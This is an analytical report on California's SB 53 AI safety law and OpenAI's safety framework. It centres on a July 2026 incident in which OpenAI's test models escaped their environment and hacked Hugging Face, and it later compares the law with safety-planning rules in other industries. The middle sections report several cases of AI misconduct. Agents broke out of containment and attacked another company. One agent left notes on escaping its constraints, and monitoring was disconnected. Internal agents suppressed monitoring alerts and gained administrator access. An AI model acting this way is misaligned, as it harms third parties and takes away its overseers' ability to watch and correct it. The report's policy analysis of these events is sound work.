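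By 18 August OpenAI had tightened its monitoring considerably. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored activity uses for inference, the running of a trained model.

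These measures address the weakness OpenAI disclosed in February, but the company attributes them to the July incident and to signs that its next model, Astra, might be even more dangerous. It doesn't mention the Midas Project's complaint or SB 53. In August, six months after promising to clarify the framework's text, OpenAI again described revisions as future work, writing that it "will evolve" the framework.

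### How might a court read an ambiguous plan?

SB 53 has no rule for interpreting a safety plan, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle disputes over what a plan means before a model is released. If the attorney general sued, a judge would have to decide what OpenAI's words meant, probably by borrowing from other areas of law.

Contract law would favor the state. Courts usually read words as a reasonable reader would, not as one side privately intended, and OpenAI first published its intended meaning on the day it released the model. Under California's Civil Code, courts also read uncertain contract language against the party that caused the uncertainty when other methods fail. A safety plan isn't a contract, since nobody negotiates it with the company, but that makes the principle more attractive here. The company alone chooses the words, and the law requires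 it to publish them so that other people can rely on them.

OpenAI would reply that a penalty differs from a contract claim, and that nobody should have to pay a penalty without fair warning of the rule. The 2025 commentary would help it show that a careful reader could have been unsure what the rule meant. The argument is weaker than usual, though, because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it at any time. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had even introduced this version as one with "clearer operational guidance".

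Another difficulty is that the framework leaves the important judgments to OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership, which appoints the group's members, makes the final decision. A judge might conclude that OpenAI had promised only to follow this process and had done so. A plan can sensibly let the company decide whether the evidence about a model is good enough, because that is a technical judgment. But if the company could also decide what the plan requires, the duty to follow it would mean very little.

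The attorney general would have other things to prove. OpenAI might deny that the Preparedness Framework was its California plan in February. It might also deny that its internal use was "large-scale", although it was already running what it called a large-scale monitoring system for internal Codex use. Or it might argue that the model was too small for the law to cover. Every OpenAI model except GPT-4.5 was too small in the estimates CSIS used.

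Ambiguity would protect OpenAI better against a claim that it misled the public than against a claim that it broke its plan. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation and the limits of its monitoring, which would help it use the good-faith defense, but that defense doesn't cover a breach of the plan itself. On the published evidence, the accusation is plausible and the Midas Project has the better reading of the text, but the state could easily lose on one of these other points.

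### Do companies gain by writing vaguely?

OpenAI's rule was specific enough for outsiders to compare it with the company's conduct. They could identify the rating that triggered it, the safeguards it called for and a published admission that the monitoring fell short. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards", the Midas Project would have had almost nothing to allege.

Companies' lawyers could learn from this to avoid ambiguous promises, because a court may choose the stricter meaning. A promise that openly leaves the decision to the company is much safer. Legal pressure could therefore make plans both clearer and weaker. Gallagher gives Anthropic's California plan as an example, saying it attaches no binding mitigations to its tiers of risk. An auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed that plan would probably find that it had.

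Precise numbers make evasion easier to see but don't prevent it. The framework xAI published in August 2025 already required a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on the MASK benchmark. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Like OpenAI, it was interpreting its own plan, but outsiders could see that the model's score exceeded the limit.

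Vague triggers are harder to check. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and Google decides whether an increase is material. In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson first said that the existing ones applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones.

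The same problem affects the most serious promise in OpenAI's framework, to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by building working attacks on previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought the models in the July incident met the Critical standard on a plain reading, but acknowledged to Nolan that the phrase about severity left room for dispute. It might, for instance, require attacks that gain deep control of an operating system.

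Commercial pressure can also affect how a company measures its models. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary policy, said its old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. There is no public evidence that such pressure changed OpenAI's judgment of GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company had an obvious interest in concluding that the model lacked autonomy.

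If OpenAI revises the rule as it promised in February, it will add the autonomy condition to the text. That would end the argument about wording and narrow the rule. The safeguards would depend on an ability that OpenAI measures by proxy and judges for itself, unless it also specifies a test for long-range autonomy and what result would show that a model has it.

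## Did the California law reach the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's test models?

California's law, SB 53, probably didn't require OpenAI to report the escape, although its text leaves more doubt than the press coverage suggests. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. There are no reports of physical injury. A company must report a harmless incident only if a model deceived it, and it isn't clear that the models deceived OpenAI. OpenAI's duty to follow its safety plan may still have applied. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November, the caption of his complaint listed two older, more general laws but not SB 53.

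### A safety test that did the damage

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the closed environment or attack another company. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released.

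The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own), according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned of the escape only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

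Switching off the filters let OpenAI measure what the models could do for someone who bypassed them, but it also made the models as dangerous as they could be. The testing itself caused the harm in July, while the AI safety plan laws set their main publication deadline at release, which makes sense if a model endangers the public mainly once people can use it.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

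A frontier developer has to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services only if it is one of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that the state legislature defined in SB 53.

| Kind of incident | What the act requires | Known facts about July | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | Unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injury | No |
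| Catastrophe | Harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The right kind of conduct, but no reported damage near the threshold | Almost certainly not |
| Harmful loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no reported injury | No |
| Deceiving the developer | A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside certain evaluations | The models got past OpenAI's controls, but perhaps not by deceiving it | Unclear |

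The July attack was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that escaped and copied every record in a bank would not meet that condition, but one that escaped and disrupted a hospital's computers would meet it if even one patient were injured as a result.

The attack also matches two of the three types of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The act defines property to include "intangible property", so stolen data could count as a loss. But the harm would have had to reach the law's thresholds for a catastrophe, and a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion in damage. A court would be unlikely to accept that a catastrophic risk "materializes"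 as soon as a model does one of the listed things and causes some harm, because that reading would make the high thresholds almost pointless.

### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

A company must tell the state if a model deceives its developer, even if nobody gets hurt. KQED left this out when it reported that companies have to tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

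The law's exclusion for safety evaluations is also narrower than the broadcaster suggested when it wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. The exclusion also applies only to deception, so if an escaped model injured someone during a safety test, the company would have to report it whatever the purpose of the test.

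The exclusion is probably meant for tests like an earlier one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which KQED also describes. A researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, and it did. Even if Mythos had used deception to get out, Anthropic could have said that the evaluation was designed to elicit it. But the model then also built a route to the wider internet. It's less clear that the exclusion would cover conduct the researcher hadn't asked for, and OpenAI hadn't asked its models to escape at all.

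OpenAI could reply that the phrase "outside of the context of an evaluation" is broad, and that a company that tells a model to find its way through complicated defenses has, in a sense, invited it to get past any defenses it meets. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the escape, but less so for any deception of the staff running the test.

The bigger obstacle to treating the attack as reportable is the requirement that the models used deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer". Breaking through a technical barrier isn't obviously deceptive, just as breaking a lock doesn't necessarily involve lying to anyone. Deceiving Hugging Face wouldn't count, because Hugging Face didn't develop the models.

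Some reports describe behavior closer to deception. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues cited press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. They also cited reports of disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. If a model disconnected the monitoring to hide its actions from staff, that would fit the definition much better than the escape does. But these reports concern events before the attack, and some of those events may have happened in evaluations designed to elicit such behavior.

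The state could more easily show that the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI described the attack as evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If a group of agents can attack a company for more than two days before their developer finds out, a similar group might do far more damage to a more important target.

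SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes. In its findings, the California Legislature wrote that incident reports should help the government respond when models develop threatening capabilities, which favors a broad reading. Another finding describes incident reporting as a way of monitoring "post-deployment impacts", which suggests that legislators were thinking of released models. But the definition isn't limited to released models, and the state's reporting system must record whether an incident was associated with a company's internal use of a model.

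The press was probably right that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack, but the main reason is the word "deceptive" in SB 53, not that the escape happened during an evaluation. OpenAI might also argue, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, that the models were too small for the law to cover. SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

The law may be more likely to cover a later discovery. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the law's exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply. Hiding an alert from the people meant to see it is also deception in a fairly ordinary sense. The state would still have to show that the behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

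Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report about these events, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. KQED reports that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the July attack. It's unclear from the statement whether those authorities included the Office of Emergency Services.

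### The same attack under the New York and Illinois acts

Neither New York's act nor Illinois's was in force in July. A similar attack in 2027 would probably raise the same questions about injury and deception in both states, because their legislatures borrowed most of California's definitions. Any report would be due sooner than in California.

New York may be able to cover such escapes without a new law, because its AI office can write further reporting rules. The office could, for example, try to require companies to report any model that leaves a test environment, whether or not the model deceives or injures anyone. Illinois gives its office no comparable power that would clearly cover these cases.

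### Did the safety plan cover models under test?

OpenAI must follow its safety plan whether or not the escape was a critical safety incident. SB 53 requires a plan to apply to the developer's frontier models and makes no exception for unreleased ones. Its definition of catastrophic risk also includes risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". A plan that covered only released models would therefore omit part of what the law requires.

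The plan must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from "internal use" of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The second phrase fits the July escape well, but the act doesn't define internal use. A company that runs hundreds of agents on its own network is using them internally in the ordinary sense. However, the legislature listed "development" and "use" separately when it defined catastrophic risk, so a court might conclude that testing counts as development rather than use.

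This uncertainty also affects the confidential summaries companies send to the Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI had to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If testing doesn't count as internal use, a company wouldn't have to report an assessment of how safely it runs its tests. Even if it does, a company that never made such an assessment would have nothing to summarize.

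Whether OpenAI broke the law would still depend on what it had promised, because SB 53 doesn't itself require a secure test environment. A company that had promised to have staff watch every hacking test in real time would break the law by leaving one unwatched over a weekend. But one that had promised only "appropriate" controls could argue that its controls were appropriate because nobody had known about the weakness the model found.

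OpenAI's most prominent promises don't clearly cover the July test. In its California plan, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model until safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but SB 53 doesn't treat internal testing as deployment. The misalignment rule at the center of the Midas Project's complaint applies more directly, but it covers "large-scale internal deployment". Hundreds of agents may count as large-scale, but OpenAI could say it was evaluating them, not deploying them. It could also argue that the rule isn't part of its current California plan.

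### Fifteen states ask OpenAI to stop testing

The Iowa Attorney General and her colleagues addressed their 3 August letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The signatories included the attorneys general of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, but not those of California, New York or Illinois. They wrote that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of documents and demanded that it protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

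They also asked OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them responsibly. This was a reasonable condition, since the tests had just harmed another company. But OpenAI needs such tests to find out whether a new model has become dangerous at hacking, so during a long halt it might release a model without knowing its abilities.

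### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, which developers would have to monitor for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls. OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which draws on a Politico report.

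OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This is better than the current definition because it covers potential harm, so nobody would have to be hurt first. But it is narrow because the danger must be to a third party's confidential information. It might not cover a model that crashed a hospital's computers without being able to read any records, or one that took over part of OpenAI's own network. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents did something like the latter, gaining administrator-level access to critical company systems.

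OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. In November, an expert panel convened by Governor Newsom was still recommending that the state widen its incident reporting rules, according to CalMatters.

Nathan Calvin of Encode called OpenAI's post a good clarification. He welcomed its specific request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. But he thought the company's line about supporting SB 53 was "a little funny", given how it had behaved at the time. The Next Web notes that OpenAI didn't support the bill until after Newsom signed it.

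Other critics were less welcoming. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider pointed out that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race while "fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

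These objections are fair comments on OpenAI's motives, but they don't count against the proposal, because a duty to monitor models under test would work the same way whoever suggested it. Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, but that the work wasn't finished because AI keeps changing.

### Which laws does California's lawsuit use?

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, which concerns conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

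SB 53 isn't in the caption, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) doesn't mention it in describing the two claims. The state could still use SB 53, because a breach of another law can show that a business practice was "unlawful". It isn't clear from the caption whether Bonta intends to do this.

Two of California Attorney General Bonta's allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which bans misleading statements and requires companies to follow their safety plans. He claims that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, although it had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

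To win under SB 53, Bonta would have to prove two things that the older laws do not require. The first is that the models were above the size threshold. The second is either that OpenAI's misleading statements were about catastrophic risk or its safety plan, or that the policies it broke included that plan. He needs to prove neither to argue that OpenAI misled its customers or created a public nuisance.

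Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides only for penalties. He is seeking penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. He has sued two OpenAI entities, so if the court found each responsible for 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for every customer OpenAI misled.

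In the complaint, Bonta states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported 80 losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of them may have been minor, though Bonta's wording makes them sound comparable to the July attack.

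Bonta says it is hard to tell because OpenAI has obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports.

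Pusateri also objected that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. Those disclosures help OpenAI argue that such models are difficult for everyone to control, but they are a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. The court had not ruled on either claim when the first reports of the suit appeared.

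### Incidents that companies don't disclose

KQED points out that nobody in government can say how often models under development have escaped without the company disclosing it. The few public cases are a poor guide because they aren't a random sample. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, had the skill to detect it and announced the break-in before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own models. If no outsider had noticed what the agents did after escaping, the public would have learned of the escape only if OpenAI had found it and chosen to reveal it.

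The number of incidents a company discloses depends on its monitoring and candor as well as its safety. A company that has disclosed none may contain its models well, but it may also have missed an escape, as OpenAI did at first, or decided not to mention one. OpenAI admitted to an attorney general who was investigating it that there had been more than 80 losses of control. This suggests that the public cases are a small fraction of the total, at least at that company.

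Voluntary disclosure can also put the more open companies at a disadvantage. Within four months of announcing its part in the attack, OpenAI had received a warning from 15 states and a lawsuit from California. A competitor whose model escaped without attacking anyone could avoid similar trouble by staying silent, which SB 53 would usually allow. A duty to report every escape would remove most of this disadvantage, but it wouldn't help with escapes that a company fails to notice.

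## Have laws that let firms write their own safety plans worked in other industries?

Some of these laws have worked reasonably well. In the 1990s, factories in US states that required pollution-prevention plans cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere did, and Salmonella in meat became less common after processors had to write hazard plans. But officials could measure toxic releases in pounds and test meat for bacteria, and federal inspectors worked in the meat plants. California has no agreed measure of catastrophic risk from AI and no inspectors.

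### Factories that had to plan for less pollution

The closest parallel to the AI laws is a group of toxic chemical laws that fourteen states adopted in the 1990s. Factories had to review how they made their products and write their own goals and procedures for reducing risk.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those covered by these laws with those in other states. Total releases, in pounds, fell more at the covered plants. These plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, which might mean switching to a less toxic solvent instead of treating the waste afterward.

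Bennear compared changes over time, so a law wouldn't look successful just because the state's factories were already clean. The method also accounts for anything that affected all factories alike, such as a national recession. The 14 states may also have been getting stricter about pollution in other ways, which is harder to rule out. Even so, the study is much stronger evidence than simply comparing releases before and after a law.

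Massachusetts claimed that its Toxics Use Reduction Act was at least partly responsible for a 41 percent fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and an 87 percent fall in toxic emissions. But *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) points out that many New England states did better than the national average, including some without a comparable law.

The Massachusetts law is almost the reverse of California's SB 53. A state-authorized planner had to certify each factory's plan, but the factory didn't have to publish or even follow it. About 80 percent of the factories in one survey still carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, probably to save money. Toxic chemicals cost money to buy and dispose of, and the state designed the planning process to help factories find reductions that made economic sense.

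The pollution laws therefore give good evidence that compulsory planning helps when the safer choice also saves money. Some AI safety work is like this, since customers don't want a model that deletes their files. But the Massachusetts results give little evidence about whether a company would postpone a profitable release because of a small risk to people who aren't customers.

Bennear's data also came from the factories, which report their releases each year to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which uses differences in when states adopted such programs, likewise finds strong evidence that they can affect pollution. But closer monitoring can raise or lower *reported* releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A factory that expects regulators to check its report may include pollution it would otherwise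 have left out.

### Hazard plans in meat and fish

Food safety rules are closer to SB 53, because food companies must follow the plans they write. Inspectors used to check meat by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules for meat and poultry plants based on a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP).

Under HACCP, a company first lists what could go wrong at each stage of production. It then finds the points where it can control each hazard and sets a limit at each point. A company that makes cooked burgers might choose the oven as a control point and set a minimum temperature. It must decide how often to check the temperature, what to do if a batch falls short, and how to keep that batch off the market. It also keeps records for inspectors. The government gives examples of hazards and limits but leaves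 the choice to the company.

After the rules took effect, the department found Salmonella about 10 to 60 percent less often in its samples, depending on the product. The combined incidence of illness from seven bacteria that federal health officials track also fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that neither comparison controls for other causes. The department had set limits for Salmonella and E. coli alongside the HACCP rules, so the declines can't be attributed to the plans alone.

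The plans were often poor. The department reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations of the HACCP rules at 44 of them. In 42 cases, the company's hazard analysis was incomplete. These figures come from a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, cited by Coglianese and Lazer. The 47 plants were slightly less than 1 percent of those the department inspected. If it chose plants it already doubted, the rate of violations across all plants would be lower.

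Inspectors were present at all of these plants and could check whether a company followed its plan, but they didn't have the expertise in microbiology to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. During that time, a plant could keep following a plan that required oven checks but didn't cover contamination at the packing table.

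An outside expert who reads an AI company's published plan may notice that it omits an important danger, but can't watch the company run its tests. SB 53 is therefore better than HACCP at exposing weak plans and worse at catching companies that don't follow them.

The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees fish processors, had fewer inspectors. It visited each processor only once a year and looked at one product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only review the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply. But sanitary practices improved, so even loosely enforced planning seems to have helped.

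### Planning for rare accidents

Chemical accidents resemble AI catastrophes more closely than food poisoning does, because they are uncommon and can kill many people at once. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The US responded with two sets of planning rules for dangerous chemicals, one in 1992 to protect workers and one in 1996 to protect the wider public.

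Companies must study what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, and follow them. The rules are more specific than SB 53. For instance, the Environmental Protection Agency requires written steps for starting a process, shutting it down in an emergency, and handling departures from normal operation. An AI plan written to that standard would have to explain, step by step, how staff would stop a model that had left its test environment.

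The amount of damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997. But the first rule came halfway through that period and the second only a year before it ended, so neither could have caused the first several years of improvement. Coglianese and Lazer also report general agreement that the rules improved safety practices, along with support from industry and unions. This evidence is encouraging but much weaker than Bennear's.

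| Program | Must the company follow its plan? | Who checks? | What can officials measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals in Massachusetts | No | A state-authorized planner certifies the plan | Chemicals used and released |
| Meat and poultry | Yes | Federal inspectors present at every plant | Bacteria in samples |
| Fish | Yes | Federal inspectors, once a year | Mainly sanitary practices |
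| Chemical accidents | Yes | Auditors every three years; government inspectors without warning | Accidents, which are rare |
| Frontier AI in California | Yes | Nobody routinely | No agreed measure of risk |

### Does frontier AI suit this kind of regulation?

Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation makes most sense when the government can't cheaply measure the result it wants and can't prescribe one method that suits every company. If officials can measure the result, they can set a limit and let companies decide how to meet it. If one method works everywhere, they can require it.

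Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement. AI lacked a rigorous science of evaluation in 2025, as Bommasani and colleagues wrote. A state can't set a limit on catastrophic risk if nobody agrees how to measure it.

The condition about methods is less clear-cut. It holds if companies differ from one another or if their technology keeps changing. The worker-safety rules for chemicals cover more than 25,000 facilities, from drug factories to wastewater plants, whereas the leading AI developers make similar products and name similar dangers in their plans. The case for flexibility in AI therefore depends mostly on how fast the technology changes. Rapid change is a good reason not to write a particular hacking test into law, but a weaker reason to leave everything to the companies, because some requirements, such as keeping test records, wouldn't become outdated with the next model.

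The government also needs to understand its goal well enough to set sensible criteria for the plans. The AI laws define a catastrophe quite precisely, in deaths, injuries and dollars, but the connection between a test result and that outcome is uncertain. An official who reads that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in most of its simulated attacks can't say how much more likely a billion-dollar cyberattack has become, whereas a food inspector who finds Salmonella in cooked chicken knows that something has gone wrong.

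Even where these conditions hold, Coglianese and Lazer expect the plans to do little unless the government can judge them, check whether companies carry them out, and penalize noncompliance. California is weakest in these three areas.

### When does it pay a company to follow its plan?

Coglianese and Lazer model a company's incentives in two stages. The company first decides whether to plan, which costs it *C*. It then learns *M*, its own gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and decides whether to go ahead. The expected penalty is *P₁* if it doesn't plan and *P₂* if it plans but doesn't follow through. Each depends on the chance of getting caught and the consequences.

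Before it plans, the company has only an estimate of *M*, called *E(M)*. Without penalties, the company will plan if *E(M)* is greater than *C*, and follow the plan if *M* is greater than zero. This gives four cases.

| Does planning pay? | Does following the plan pay? | What must the state enforce? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Companies that join voluntary environmental schemes to cut waste |
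| No | Yes | Planning | Toxic chemicals in Massachusetts |
| Yes | No | Following the plan | A company that finds cleaner production costs more than it expected |
| No | No | Both | Food safety |

The leading AI companies wrote safety plans before any law required them, so they probably benefit from planning, perhaps because it reassures customers and staff. They may not benefit from following a plan when it delays a model and a rival is close behind. That would put these companies in the third row, where the state has to concentrate on whether they follow their plans.

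With a penalty in place, a company that cares only about money will follow its plan if *M* is greater than −*P₂*, meaning that following the plan costs less than the expected penalty for breaking it. Suppose a promised round of testing would cost an AI developer $5 million in delay. If the chance of having to pay California's $1 million maximum were 1 in 10, the expected fine would be only $100,000, so the company would skip the tests. *P₂* also includes bad publicity and lost customers, which may matter far more than the fine to a well-known developer.

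The model also shows that making companies follow their plans can discourage them from planning. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a company with a 10 percent chance of finding, through planning, a change that would save it $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so planning is worthwhile if it costs less than that. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance of finding a measure that helps only the public, which the government would force the company to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The company would then expect to lose $100,000 by planning, so it would rather not do it.

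The law requires an AI developer to have a plan, but the developer can still avoid learning what its models can do. If its plan requires expensive safeguards whenever a test shows that a model can help make a pathogen, it has a reason to promise fewer or easier tests. It could also loosen the plan's rules about which results require safeguards. xAI removed numerical limits from its plan, which fits this prediction, though the company may have had other reasons.

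Regulators can counter this if they can see the data behind a plan, have the skill to judge whether the plan fits the data, and can check what the company then does. SB 53 gives them summaries of the data but little help with judging the plan or checking the company's conduct. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that a company is most tempted to hide the hazards that outsiders are least likely to find without its help. The company's expertise is the main reason for letting it write the plan, and that expertise would be most useful in these cases.

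### Which companies keep their promises?

Some managers obey rules because they think they should, not only for financial reasons, and a company may take rules it wrote itself more seriously than rules a government imposed. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) finds that self-regulation can draw on such motives but can't replace traditional enforcement, which works partly through fear of punishment. It also finds that companies with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves.

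The same researchers reached a similar result in an earlier working paper on companies that look for their own violations and report them to regulators. According to strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, self-policing can improve performance at companies with good compliance records but is unlikely to help those with a history of violations. A law that relies on self-regulation may therefore be least effective at the companies legislators are most concerned about.

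If the same is true of AI, regulators should consider a developer's record as well as the quality of its plan, because a careless company can hire good lawyers to write an excellent plan. SB 53 is too new for companies to have much of a record under it, but regulators can look at whether they kept their earlier voluntary promises. One episode, such as xAI's release of a coding model that exceeded the company's own dishonesty limit, doesn't establish a pattern, but an attorney general with limited staff could reasonably look first at companies with several such episodes.

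A voluntary program can also have much the same requirements as a law. Coglianese and Nash (2006) describe Responsible Care, a program in which the chemical industry's trade association requires its members to assess accident risks, write emergency plans, train employees and inform nearby communities. Federal accident rules demand many of the same things. The law's advantage is inspections and penalties, so a state that passes a planning law but uses neither may get little more than the industry would have done anyway.

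### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Meat processing and AI development are most alike in that companies know more than their regulators. A meat processor knows its production line better than an inspector does, and OpenAI knows its models better than California's regulators do. In both industries, companies can use that knowledge to find hazards or to hide them.

SB 53 covers at most eight AI developers, by Brookings' estimate, while the Department of Agriculture had about 5,000 plants to inspect. The number of plants helps explain why reviewing their plans would take years. A handful of experts could read every AI developer's plan in detail, even if the plans were long, and question the people who wrote them. Coglianese and Lazer note that Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the US agency, which has fewer resources for each site, checks them afterward. With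 so few plans to review, cost would not be a good reason for California to do neither.

However, it is harder to find out whether SB 53 works when it covers so few companies, and no statistical study of it is likely to be as convincing as Bennear's. She could detect an effect because she had thousands of plants on each side of the comparison, so the peculiarities of any one plant hardly mattered. With eight developers, a change of chief executive at one of them could affect the results more than the law does.

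Researchers would also need a common unit of measurement. Pounds of a given chemical can be compared between Ohio and Massachusetts, although some chemicals are more toxic than others. AI test results have no such unit, and a high score can mean that a model is dangerous or that the test was easy. If the companies' results improved after 2026, researchers would find it hard to tell whether the models had become safer or the companies had chosen tests that made their models look safer.

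Another problem is that AI changes quickly. A meat plant can use much the same oven for years, so its hazard analysis is worth reviewing even if the review takes a year. An AI developer may release several models in that year, each with abilities the safety plan didn't cover. Reviewers would have to finish within weeks, and a plan that was adequate in January might be inadequate by summer even if the company had followed it fully.

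The greatest difference is how often harm occurs. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, officials linked unsafe food to about 76 million illnesses and 5,000 deaths in the US each year. With harm this common, officials can see within a few years whether safety is improving. AI catastrophes as SB 53 defines them should be very rare, so their absence is weak evidence that safety plans work. If the chance of one were 1 percent a year and good safety plans halved it, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 percent without the plans and 95 percent with them.

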